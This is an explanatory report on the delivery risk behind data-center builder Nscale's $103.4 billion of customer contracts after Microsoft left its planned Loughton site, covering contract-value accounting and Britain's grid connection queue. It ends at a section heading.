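# Delivery risk behind Nscale's $103.4 billion of contracts after Microsoft left the Loughton data center

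## Nscale's business and Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton

Nscale is a London company that builds data centers, fills them with AI chips and rents out the computing power. In October 2026 Microsoft, one of its two largest customers, pulled out of a data center that Nscale was planning at Loughton in Essex, just northeast of London. A month earlier Nscale had applied to sell shares to the public in New York, with a headline figure of $103.4 billion in customer contracts. Nearly all of those contracts were for services that had not yet started, so losing a customer at an unbuilt site was directly relevant to the value of the shares.

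News of Microsoft's exit came at a bad time for Nscale, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*, reported that the sale could raise up to $3 billion and might take place that same month. Dina also reported that investors were already wary of the sector, with shares in CoreWeave, an American rival, falling 25% in the week before the news and the Australian firm Firmus abandoning its own listing for lack of support. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, presented the exit as a threat to the share sale. However, a person familiar with the matter told the news agency AFP that Loughton made up only a small portion of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

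### What a neocloud sells

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out large clusters of AI chips. General cloud providers such as Microsoft also rent out chips, but alongside storage, databases and office software. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. Developers use thousands of them together to train an AI model, and more to run it for users afterwards. Nscale supplies the chips, buildings, power and software for this work. Its competitors include CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026).

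Microsoft leases capacity from Nscale to provide Azure, its cloud service. This gives Microsoft access to chips without having to build and power every site itself. Nscale takes on that work and the borrowing it requires in return for a multi-year contract. Revenue from the service begins only when the chips are running.

Data center companies usually give a site's size in megawatts, because the electricity a site can draw limits the number of chips it can run. A megawatt is a million watts and measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Nscale planned 23,040 chips for the first 50 megawatts at Loughton, or about 2.2 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it. Its plan for a site in Texas has nearly the same ratio, with about 104,000 chips of the same model in roughly 240 megawatts. At that rate, each 10-megawatt shortfall would leave about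 4,500 chips without power.

A powered site has enough electricity available to run the planned chips. A site is not powered if it has only land, planning permission and a place in the grid queue, or if its agreed connection is still years away. In July 2026, for example, the Loughton site had planning permission, a customer and a 90-megawatt grid connection, but the electricity would not arrive in time for the planned opening, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*.

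Much of what outsiders know about Nscale's contracts comes from its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. An S-1 contains the company's accounts, a description of its business and a list of risks. Under US law, a company is answerable to buyers of its shares for material misstatements in the S-1, so the figures in it deserve more trust than those in a press release. Companies commonly leave the share price blank until a later amendment. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) noted that Nscale did this, and the price range was still blank in the amended version that EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) covered in mid-November.

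### From crypto mining to a New York filing

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner based in Melbourne. Like Nscale, a crypto miner looks for cheap electricity and fills halls with processors. The Australian entrepreneur Josh Payne founded Nscale in 2024 and is its chief executive. According to the Financial Times, quoted in Wikipedia's *NScale*, the company emerged publicly after raising $155 million in December 2024, while it was winding down its bitcoin operations.

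Nscale then grew very fast. In September 2025 it raised $1.1 billion in a round led by Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. Aker put in $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). That implies a value of about $3.1 billion for the whole company. On 9 March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a further $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, in a round led by Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries. Nvidia and Dell, which sell equipment that Nscale buys, also invested. Sheryl Sandberg, formerly chief operating officer of Meta, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo, joined the board.

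In the same announcement, Nscale argued that the market was limited by the ability to deploy capacity and run it reliably, not by a shortage of demand. This fairly describes Nscale's own position. Over two and a half years, according to Reuters, its contracts went from a total value of $100 million to over $103 billion, while its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million.

On 18 September 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed its S-1. It planned to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol NSCL. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley led the 23 underwriters, the banks that place new shares with investors. According to press reports, Nscale was seeking a valuation of up to $35 billion.

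### Loughton, from announcement to exit

The Loughton project became public on 16 September 2025, as one of a set of American technology investments timed to President Donald Trump's state visit to Britain. Nscale (2025) announced that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" on the site, which was to house the country's largest AI supercomputer. The site would start with 50 megawatts of capacity and could grow to 90. The first 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips were due in the first quarter of 2027 and would support Azure services across the UK. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave statements of support. Nscale pledged £2 billion to build and open the facility.

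A month later Nscale (2025) announced a much larger deal with Microsoft that again included the Loughton plan. The deal covered about 200,000 GB300 chips across four countries: roughly 104,000 in Texas, 52,000 at Narvik in Norway, 23,000 at Loughton and 12,600 at Sines in Portugal. Loughton accounted for about 12% of the chips. Microsoft and Nscale have since discussed further capacity in West Virginia, which would reduce the British share further. These numbers are consistent with the remark to AFP that Loughton was a small part of the relationship, although chip counts are only a rough guide to contract value.

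The opening date is harder to establish because accounts dated different things. Nscale's announcements gave early 2027 as the date for the chips. In March 2026, Computer Weekly still reported in *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* that the site would go live in the last quarter of 2026, and the electricity supply was due by the end of that year. By July the opening had moved to 2027. The Telegraph then reported that the grid connection would miss that date as well, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. The newspaper added that Nscale could face financial penalties if it had promised customers capacity by a fixed date, but did not establish that the Loughton agreement contained such a promise. By then Nscale was looking into generating electricity at the site, and a spokesperson said the company was fully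 committed to the project.

On Sunday 18 October 2026, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had recently terminated its agreement for Loughton and that grid officials did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s. Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters that day. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported on Monday that the company had also declined to comment to the BBC. Microsoft confirmed the withdrawal to AFP the same Monday, with a spokesperson saying that "this decision relates to a single site" and that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with Nscale.

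Nscale told several news organizations that it remained committed to Loughton and the UK, and that it was exploring other power sources for the site and other places in Britain where it might expand. It called its relationship with Microsoft strong and long-term, and said that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts". Ingham noted that the two companies were still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. But Loughton had lost its only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), and Nscale did not name a replacement.

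### Why Microsoft left

Statements from both companies indicate that Microsoft has left the project and that the site has a serious problem with its grid supply, but neither company has said publicly that the power problem caused the exit. The Telegraph gave no reason for Microsoft's decision, as Reuters noted when it relayed the story, and Microsoft's one-sentence statement to AFP described only the scope of the decision.

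Several news reports nonetheless gave a definite cause. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns over power supply, and *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) did so in its headline. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft withdrew because of the grid, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's latest AI data center problem isn't AI, it's electricity*. The text of the Windows Central article is more cautious than its title, suggesting only that the two problems could be connected.

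It is reasonable to infer that Microsoft withdrew because of the grid delay. Microsoft wanted the capacity from early 2027, but the building would not have electricity until the 2030s, when the GB300 would be an old chip. Microsoft also kept its other projects with Nscale, which suggests a problem with this site rather than a wider falling-out. Nscale itself brought up the grid when reporters asked about Microsoft, which comes close to conceding the link.

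The late grid connection may not fully explain Microsoft's withdrawal. The delay had been public since July, and Nscale was looking for a way around it. If on-site generation could have powered the building much sooner, Microsoft must have found that option too uncertain, too slow or otherwise unattractive, or had its own reasons for wanting less capacity in Britain. The fuel cells that Nscale was considering can run on natural gas, which could have conflicted with a customer's emissions targets. Cost may also have been a factor. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI withdrew from a separate British project with Nscale and Nvidia and publicly blamed high energy costs, which are a different problem from a late connection. No published evidence shows that any of these considerations influenced Microsoft's decision.

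Microsoft appears to have ended the arrangement rather than let a commitment lapse. Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported that Microsoft "terminated its agreement" for the data center, and the BBC understood that it had terminated its involvement. Neither Reuters nor the BBC reported that Microsoft had moved the order to another Nscale site. Nscale's statement mentioned "other expansion sites" but did not connect them with Microsoft. Reuters, the BBC and AFP did not report the contractual ground for the termination, so it is unclear whether a missed date gave Microsoft the right to leave, or whether either side owed the other any money.

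Even the type of agreement is uncertain. AFP described a lease of computing capacity, while the BBC reported that Microsoft had earmarked part of a $30 billion UK investment to fund the supercomputer. Nscale used the words "commitment" and "plans" in its own announcements, which are not fully reliable evidence of what Microsoft had signed. On 5 November 2026, less than three weeks after the Loughton news, Nscale corrected its year-old announcement of the larger deal, withdrawing a statement that Microsoft held an option on a second, 700-megawatt phase in Texas.

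The termination date also matters for the share sale. Nscale calculated its $103.4 billion of contracts as of 31 August 2026 and filed the S-1 on 18 September. The Telegraph reported that the termination happened "recently", which could mean before or after either date, so it is unclear whether the Loughton agreement was still in force on 31 August.

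## What the $103.4 billion figure counts

The $103.4 billion is roughly what customers would pay Nscale if every contract it held on 31 August 2026 ran to the end of its term. Nscale calls this "active and contracted" total contract value, or TCV. About $2.6 billion, or 2.5%, was active, meaning the service was already running. The other $100.8 billion came from contracts whose service had not begun, and Nscale will earn it only if it completes the data centers those contracts depend on.

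### Contract value, revenue and remaining performance obligations

TCV covers customer agreements over their whole terms, not sales that Nscale has already recorded, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). A multi-year deal enters the total at its full value as soon as both sides sign, which can be years before a chip switches on, as The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* explained in August. (The $51 billion in that title was the contract total at the time, not the amount Nscale hoped to raise.)

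Suppose a customer signs a five-year contract worth $1 billion for a building due to open in 2028. Nscale's contracted TCV rises by $1 billion on signing, but its revenue does not change. When the building opens, the $1 billion moves from contracted to active TCV, and Nscale starts recording about $200 million of revenue a year. If the building opens a year late, the contract's TCV stays at $1 billion, but the first revenue arrives in 2029.

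Accountants use a stricter measure, remaining performance obligations (RPO), which is the part of the agreed price for services a company has promised but not yet supplied. US and international accounting rules require listed companies to disclose RPO in the notes to their accounts, whereas total contract value (TCV) is Nscale's own measure and has no standard definition. Unlike TCV, RPO also falls as a company delivers the services. This makes little difference for Nscale so far, because its revenue from the start of 2024 to September 2026 was about $360 million, or 0.3% of the $103.4 billion.

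RPO's limits on uncertain amounts matter more. A company may include a variable payment only to the extent that it is unlikely to have to reverse the revenue later. It must leave out optional purchases. If a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, RPO covers only the period before the customer can do so. RPO also excludes lease income, and some contracts for dedicated computing equipment qualify as leases. A company's RPO can therefore be well below its TCV even if the contracts are sound.

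An RPO figure would still be subject to delivery risk, because a binding contract for a data center that does not yet exist can count towards RPO as well as TCV. EconoTimes' accounts of the S-1 give no RPO figure for Nscale, so they do not show how far its RPO differs from its TCV.

### Conditions on delivery and customer options

Nscale describes its contracts as take-or-pay, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it. This protects Nscale if a customer needs fewer chips than it ordered, but not if Nscale is late, because the customer can't take capacity that doesn't exist yet. Under one of its agreements with the AI developer Anthropic, for example, the service term for each batch of capacity starts only when Anthropic accepts that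 batch.

The effect of a late site on TCV depends on the contract's end date. If the service term starts later but keeps its length, the total does not change, and an investor looking only at TCV would not see the delay. If the end date is fixed, each month of delay removes a month of payments. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft's contracts allow for payments through December 2033, but did not say whether that date would move if a site opened late. If a customer leaves altogether, TCV falls by the full remaining value of its contract.

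The total also seems to include the maximum amounts customers might pay. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft's contracts permit payments of up to about $43.8 billion and Anthropic's up to about $44.6 billion. Together, these maximums come to $88.4 billion, or 85.5% of the total, which is close to the share of about 85% that EconoTimes gave for the two customers. If Nscale provided that percentage and EconoTimes did not calculate it, Nscale counted the maximums in full. The reports do not explain what would make the actual payments smaller.

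Options and preliminary agreements appear to be excluded from the total. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch, Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Nscale's active and contracted capacity across all its sites was 1.37 gigawatts, including about 0.46 gigawatts for Anthropic at Monarch. The remaining 0.91 gigawatts is too little to include the capacity in Microsoft's letter. SiliconANGLE wrote in August that Microsoft had "commissioned" the 1.35 gigawatts, which makes the commitment sound firmer than it was.

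On 29 September 2026, Anthropic exercised a right to negotiate for a second building on the campus, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian trade report on Nscale's amended S-1. The total in that amendment was only $2.4 billion higher than in the original, far too small a rise to include another building on the scale of the first. Here too, Nscale evidently counts the money only after an agreement is signed, so the main uncertainty in the $103.4 billion is delivery, not whether customers will take up options.

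### The annual revenue that the total implies

The contracts run for an average of 5.7 years, according to investor documents that the news site The Information reviewed and The Energy Mag summarized. Dividing $103.4 billion by 5.7 gives about $18.1 billion a year. The Next Web (2026) reported that Nscale showed investors the same revenue figure, along with adjusted earnings of about $13.6 billion, and called both illustrative, not formal guidance. The match suggests that Nscale calculated its revenue figure the same way instead of forecasting when each site would open.

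Nscale's actual revenue is far smaller. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) cites the S-1 for revenue of $19.1 million in 2024, $33.0 million in 2025 and $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. Doubling the half-year figure gives an annual rate of $281 million. The implied $18 billion a year is about 64 times that.

The multiple is falling quickly. Nscale's amended S-1 of 12 November included an unaudited revenue estimate of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reported. That leaves about $167 million for the third quarter, more than Nscale earned in the first half of the year. (*行业风声鹤唳之际仍冲刺纽交所！“英伟达系”新云Nscale更新IPO招股书* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 金融界, mistakenly gives the nine-month total as third-quarter revenue.) At the third-quarter rate, Nscale would earn about $670 million a year, and the implied figure is 27 times that.

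The $18 billion gives a useful sense of scale but is a poor forecast for any particular year. Nscale would earn that much only while all the contracts were running at once, and their start dates are far apart. It plans to start installing chips for one Portuguese project in late 2027 and expects the first power at Monarch in the first half of 2028. Some of today's contracts may be close to expiring when the last ones begin. The true annual figure would also be below $18 billion if the average contract length gives small and large contracts equal weight and the large ones run longer.

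Spreading contract value over 5.7 years gives only a rough estimate of revenue. For the $2.6 billion of active TCV, it gives about $114 million a quarter, but Nscale's third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher. The active contracts may be shorter than average, or capacity that started in September may have added to the quarter's revenue.

### The chips, sites and power behind the value

Nscale was running five data centers in Ireland, Norway and Portugal when it filed the S-1, and was working on Monarch and 11 other projects, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Four of the five running sites were colocation centers, which Nscale shares with other companies. It therefore had much less experience running whole data centers of its own than the total of 17 sites might suggest.

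About 25,000 of Nscale's 461,000 active and contracted chips were running at the end of August. The 461,000 includes those 25,000, although Deutscher wrote that Nscale had "another" 461,000 on its books. ServerNews reported that the five running sites had a combined 55 megawatts. This fits the chip count, since it works out to 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the same ratio as in Nscale's plans for Loughton and Texas.

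The running share is 2.5% by contract value, 4% by power and 5.4% by number of chips. It is lowest by value because the contracts still to start are worth more per chip, with about $231,000 of contracted TCV for each future chip compared with about $104,000 of active TCV for each running chip. Many of the future chips are Nvidia's Vera Rubin, a newer model than the GB300 planned for Loughton. Longer contract terms may also explain some of the gap.

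ServerNews attributed 1 gigawatt of the 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity to Nscale's own sites and 165 megawatts to colocation. It did not say how Nscale would provide the remaining 200 megawatts or so.

The S-1 also lists a pipeline of 10 gigawatts of potential power capacity, most of which has no customer. EconoTimes reported that the pipeline includes sites Nscale owns or controls for the long term and agreements to buy power. Most of it comes from Nscale's acquisition of Monarch, a campus that the company says could grow beyond 8 gigawatts. In March 2026, Computer Weekly had put the whole pipeline at just over 1.3 gigawatts. Active and contracted capacity is about 14% of the 10 gigawatts, and the capacity running at the end of August is about 0.5%.

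### How the total doubled in August

Nscale's contracts totaled $38 billion at the end of 2025, about $51 billion in early August 2026, and $103.4 billion by the end of August. Agreements with Anthropic account for up to $44.6 billion, or 85%, of the $52.4 billion increase in August. Nscale signed them on 25 August, six days before the count.

| Date of figures | Active and contracted TCV | Active TCV | Active share | Chips active and contracted | Chips running |
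|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $38bn | $0.5bn | 1.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Early August 2026 | about $51bn | not reported | not reported | nearly 289,000 | about 25,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | $103.4bn | $2.6bn | 2.5% | 461,000 | about 25,000 |
| Amended S-1, November 2026 | $105.8bn | $6.4bn | 6.0% | 461,000 | about 50,000 |

The total doubled while the number of running chips stayed the same, so the contracts signed in August reduced the active share. If Nscale had counted before it signed with Anthropic, the total would have been about $58.8 billion and the active share 4.4%.

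About $7.8 billion of the increase did not come from Anthropic. Some of it may have come from Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, which committed in August to renting up to 100,000 chips. Deutscher reported that Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal. But $7.8 billion looks too small for 100,000 chips, which would cost $10.4 billion even at the $104,000 per chip of the contracts already running. The added power also looks too small. Nscale's capacity rose from 831 megawatts in early August to 1,370 at the end of the month, and Anthropic's 460 megawatts leaves only about 80 of that increase for everyone else. A hundred thousand chips would need at least 220. Nscale may have counted only part of Figure's commitment, or may have already included some of it in the early August total.

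After August, by contrast, Nscale brought two more sites into service, doubling the number of running chips to about 50,000. Active TCV rose by $3.8 billion while the total barely changed. Nscale's whole business depends on turning contracts into running capacity in this way, and the new sites show that it can do so at a modest scale, though about 411,000 chips had yet to enter service.

### Whether Loughton was in the total, and how much it was worth

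Nscale does not appear to have disclosed whether the $103.4 billion included Loughton. Microsoft was the site's only announced customer, so any value Nscale had counted for the site would probably have been lost when Microsoft left. The companies' statements at the time gave no reason for the exit. But 金融界 reported that Darren Hardman, Microsoft's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, said in an October interview that the exit was connected to Nscale's difficulty securing a stable power supply.

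Nscale's amended S-1, filed several weeks after the exit became public, does not settle whether the total included Loughton. The total rose slightly, while the chip count and capacity stayed at about 461,000 and 1.37 gigawatts. Removing Loughton's 23,040 chips and 50 megawatts would have lowered them to about 438,000 and 1.32 gigawatts. Nscale may have already left Loughton out in August, because Microsoft had terminated by then or had never signed a firm contract. It could also have replaced the lost chips with other orders, or carried over the old chip and power figures. ServerNews gave no exact date for the new figures, and the increase in total contract value does not favor any of these explanations, because new contracts could have more than offset the loss of Loughton.

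Two rough estimates indicate how much was at stake if Loughton was included.

Loughton's 23,040 chips were 5.0% of the 461,000, and the same share of $103.4 billion gives an estimate of about $5.2 billion for the site. This is probably too high, because it prices each Loughton chip at the overall average of about $224,000. That average includes the Anthropic agreements and other contracts for Vera Rubin chips, which appear to be worth considerably more per chip than contracts for the older GB300.

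**An estimate from Microsoft's 2025 agreement** should be closer, because it uses the price of similar chips for the same customer. News reports valued the agreement at up to $14 billion, but sources disagree about how many chips that covered. Nscale's announcement covered about 200,000. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that the $14 billion was for 300,000 chips at four sites. Sacra, which researches private companies, applied it only to the 104,000 chips in Texas and 12,600 in Portugal, and listed a separate $6.2 billion contract for 52,000 chips in Norway.

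| Basis of estimate | Value per chip | Loughton's value | Share of $103.4bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all active and contracted chips | $224,000 | $5.2bn | 5.0% |
| $14bn for 116,600 chips (Sacra) | $120,000 | $2.8bn | 2.7% |
| $14bn for 200,000 chips (Nscale's announced total) | $70,000 | $1.6bn | 1.6% |
| $14bn for 300,000 chips (SiliconANGLE) | $47,000 | $1.1bn | 1.0% |

Sacra's division is the most convincing. The Norwegian contract works out at about $119,000 per chip, almost exactly the same as Texas and Portugal. The contracts already running at the end of August are also close, at $104,000 per chip. Dividing $14 billion by 200,000 chips probably includes Norwegian chips that had a separate contract, and the count of 300,000 is well above the number in Nscale's announcement.

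The $2.8 billion is still an estimate. It assumes that Microsoft agreed to a price at Loughton similar to that in the $14 billion contract, which by Sacra's account did not cover Loughton. Nscale also seems to have changed its plans since 2025. In early August 2026, about 194,000 of its 289,000 active and contracted chips were Vera Rubins, leaving only about 95,000 of other types, fewer than half the number of GB300s in the original agreement. Deutscher reported that some of the equipment in Texas would use the newer chips.

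If the Loughton contract was included in the $103.4 billion, it probably accounted for between 1% and 3% of the total. At $2.8 billion, it would have been worth slightly more than all the contracts Nscale had running on 31 August combined.

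## The grid connection at Loughton

Nscale could not earn anything at Loughton until the site had electricity. The company was waiting for a 90-megawatt grid connection, about as much power as 315,000 homes use, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026). Unfinished work on the high-voltage network around London, which Nscale does not control, probably caused the delay to the 2030s.

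### How a large British site gets electricity

Britain's electricity network has two layers. The transmission network carries power over long distances at very high voltage, and National Grid owns it in England and Wales. Regional distribution networks draw power from the transmission network and deliver it to most customers at lower voltages. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, runs the system as a whole. Ofgem, the energy regulator, licenses the network companies and approves the rules for connecting to their networks.

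A developer can apply to join either layer. Applications for a transmission connection go to NESO, and those for a distribution connection to the local network company, according to Slaughter and May's *Securing grid access*. The local company at Loughton is UK Power Networks, which serves London and much of eastern and south-eastern England. It reportedly gave Nscale its latest date, so Nscale was probably waiting for a distribution connection.

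The local company first works out whether its own cables and substations can carry the extra load. It then makes an offer that sets out the capacity, the cost of the work and an expected date. A large site can also overload the transmission network that feeds the local one, so the local company may have to involve NESO to check for this. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on data center connections, calls this check a Transmission Entry Assessment. If the transmission network needs new lines or transformers, the site may have to wait for National Grid to build them, even if the local cables are ready.

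Once the developer accepts the offer, the project joins a queue for network capacity. It stays there while the developer arranges planning permission, finance and construction, and the network companies do their own construction work. A developer can therefore have a connection agreement for years without receiving any electricity.

### The reform of the queue

For years the queue for grid connections was first come, first served, so stalled projects held up others that were ready to build. NESO's *About Connections Reform* put the old queue at more than 738 gigawatts, over three times the clean generating capacity Britain needed by 2030. Ofgem approved a new system in April 2025. Projects now must show that they have land and are making progress with planning before they get a confirmed place. Generators and batteries must also fit the government's plans for clean power.

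NESO published the reformed queue on 8 December 2025. Walker Morris' *New connections delivery pipeline explained* puts it at 381.5 gigawatts, with 283 gigawatts of generation and storage and 99 gigawatts of demand from sites connecting directly to the transmission network.

The reform helped sites that use electricity much less than those that produce it. It removed over 300 gigawatts of surplus generation and storage, but made no similar cut to demand projects because they did not have to match any national plan. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the reformed process does not cover demand connected to the distribution networks. If Loughton was in that group, the reform could have helped it only indirectly, by freeing capacity on the transmission network. In March, the UK Government acknowledged in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) that the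 benefits depended heavily on location and that some demand projects would not connect any sooner.

### How Loughton's date moved to the 2030s

Loughton was already behind schedule before the grid connection delayed it. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) attributed the missed 2026 opening to planning delays, while Eastern Eye reported that Nscale had moved the date to early 2027 to get the latest Nvidia processors. Both may have contributed. InternetUA reported that the site was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026, so the data center would probably not have been ready at the end of that year, when the power was first due.

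By July Nscale had planning permission, and electricity had become the main obstacle. Pratty's *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) relayed the first reports of the grid delay on 13 July but gave no new date. On 4 October InternetUA, citing the technology site TechRadar, reported that UK Power Networks had told Nscale it could not provide the required power until the early 2030s. The much longer delay was public two weeks before the news of Microsoft's exit.

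The reports differ on which company told Nscale about the grid problem. In July The Next Web named National Grid, not UK Power Networks. Both accounts could be true if UK Power Networks was dealing with Nscale but could not supply the site until National Grid had finished its work. According to EconoTimes, UK Power Networks would not discuss an individual project with The Guardian, but said that many data centers were waiting for work on the wider transmission network. Nscale's description of a "London-wide grid issue" also suggests that the problem was in the transmission network rather than a local cable.

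Neither network company appears to have identified the upgrade that Loughton needs. ITPro's *National Grid plans major works to accommodate London data centers* describes several National Grid projects under way in London, including London Power Tunnels 2 and the North London Reinforcement, but there is no public evidence that Loughton is waiting for either.

It is also unclear whether Nscale could get part of the power sooner. The first phase needed only 50 of the 90 megawatts, and the reported warning concerned the full amount. The government's consultation mentions "ramped" connections, which start small and grow, and "non-firm" ones, which the network can cut back when capacity is short. A ramped connection could have let Nscale open the first phase before the rest of the power arrived. A non-firm one would be harder to use, because a customer paying for thousands of chips expects them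 to run almost all the time. In October, Nscale was seeking an earlier connection, EconoTimes reported, but had not announced one.

A delay of this length could use up most of a customer's contract. If the power arrived at the start of 2031, it would be about four years late, and the average contract lasts 5.7 years. If Microsoft's payments for Loughton had to end in December 2033, the last date its agreements with Nscale allow, Microsoft could have used the site for at most three years.

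### Fuel cells as a substitute for the grid

Nscale's best-known alternative was to generate electricity at the site. In July The Telegraph reported that Nscale had held talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of solid oxide fuel cells. The fuel cells would power the data center until the grid connection was ready.

A solid oxide fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without a flame. Heat and steam first turn the gas into a mixture rich in hydrogen and carbon monoxide. This mixture flows along one side of a hot ceramic layer, with air on the other. Oxygen from the air passes through the ceramic as charged particles and reacts with the fuel. The reaction releases electrons, which flow through a circuit. The waste products are mainly water and carbon dioxide.

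The process largely avoids air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides but still emits carbon dioxide, although Data Centre Review described it as free of the emissions typical of burning fuel. A plant that turned 55% of the energy in its gas into electricity, which is typical for this technology, would need about 91 megawatts of gas to produce 50 megawatts of power. Running all year, it would release roughly 160,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

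Nscale would need a gas connection large enough for the plant, and other data center developers are also seeking gas connections. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) counted about 117 active cases of customers seeking to join the gas networks. Ofgem believed these were mainly data center developers hoping to open their sites before their electricity connections were ready. The count includes everything from first enquiries to formal applications. It does not support InternetUA's statement, taken from TechRadar, that about 100 data centers were planning to build their own gas power stations.

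Planning and emissions rules could add time and cost. In England, a gas-fueled power plant of more than 50 megawatts generally needs consent from the government, while a smaller one needs permission from the local council. Loughton's first phase is right at that limit, and spare fuel cells for breakdowns could take it over. The UK's carbon trading scheme applies to plants with more than 20 megawatts of fuel input and treats any oxidation of fuel as combustion, so Nscale would probably have to buy allowances for its emissions. News reports on the talks do not indicate whether the site's existing planning permission covers a power plant.

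There is also no published price, plant size or gas supply agreement for Loughton. Bloom declined to comment in July, according to The Energy Mag, and by October Nscale was still only "exploring alternative power sources". The technology is available. Bloom already has fuel cells at a data center in Manchester, according to Data Centre Review, and a deal to supply 19 sites run by the data center company Equinix. In May 2026 the British energy company Centrica and Delta Electronics also began offering fuel cells to data centers in the UK and Europe (Alsop, 2026, *Centrica and Delta launch scalable off‑grid fuel cell power solution*).

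The delay of the grid connection to the 2030s changed the case for fuel cells. In July they looked like a temporary supply, which would have left Nscale with expensive equipment it might soon not need. With a wait of several years, Nscale could spread the cost over more electricity, but it would also have to buy gas and account for the emissions for much of the working life of its first chips.

### How much demand is waiting

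Loughton is a small part of a large queue for grid connections. Contracts for new electricity demand in Britain rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, according to Ofgem's July 2026 consultation. About 73 gigawatts of this was for data centers. By comparison, Great Britain's peak demand was 45 gigawatts.

| Size of data center | Projects in the queue | Total megawatts | Share of data center queue |
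|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 | 0.1% |
| 10–50 MW | 47 | 1,370 | 1.9% |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 | 4.8% |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 | 50.2% |
| Over 500 MW | 40 | 31,408 | 43.0% |

At 90 megawatts, Loughton would account for about 0.1% of the total. The 206 projects above 100 megawatts make up 93% of it.

Developers will not build most of this on any plausible view of the market. Ofgem estimated that building all 315 projects would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. It found that developers were encouraged to apply for several sites and finish only a few because a place in the queue was cheap to hold and could greatly increase the value of land. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers of at least 9 gigawatts of battery projects in the transmission queue also changed their applications to data centers.

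Speculative applications slow down real projects because network companies have to plan for all of them, but the missing lines would still have to be built if those applications were removed. Ofgem's June update described construction time as a key source of delay, and the government blamed "decades of underinvestment" for part of the problem. Nscale may therefore have to wait for grid construction near London even if many other projects drop out.

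### What the government and network companies are doing

Ofgem's main proposal is a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for data centers above 40 megawatts. The developer would get it back when the site received power and lose it if the project left the queue. For Loughton's 90 megawatts, the deposit would be between £21 million and £64 million. The proposal covers existing projects, including those on distribution networks whose effect on the transmission network must be assessed.

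A second proposal, which could be more awkward for Nscale, would require developers to show at set stages that they had a credible customer or end user, had ordered major electrical equipment and could finance the project. Those that failed could lose their place in the queue. With Microsoft gone, Nscale might have to find another customer to keep its connection, but the late connection makes the site harder to sell. The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026. The trade body techUK supported urgent reform in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026).

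The government wants to reserve network capacity for projects it considers strategically important, including those in its AI Growth Zones, where it is trying to speed up the building of large data centers. It also runs a Connections Accelerator Service, which began as a pilot in December 2025 and works with developers and network companies to look for ways to connect projects sooner. The service does not guarantee an earlier date, and Nscale has not said publicly whether Loughton is receiving its help. A plan to let developers build more of their own high-voltage equipment applies only to the transmission system, so it may help little at Loughton.

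According to InternetUA, National Grid told The Guardian that it was working with NESO, the local network companies and customers to speed up connections where possible. The statement included no earlier date for Loughton.

### How far the problem is specific to Britain

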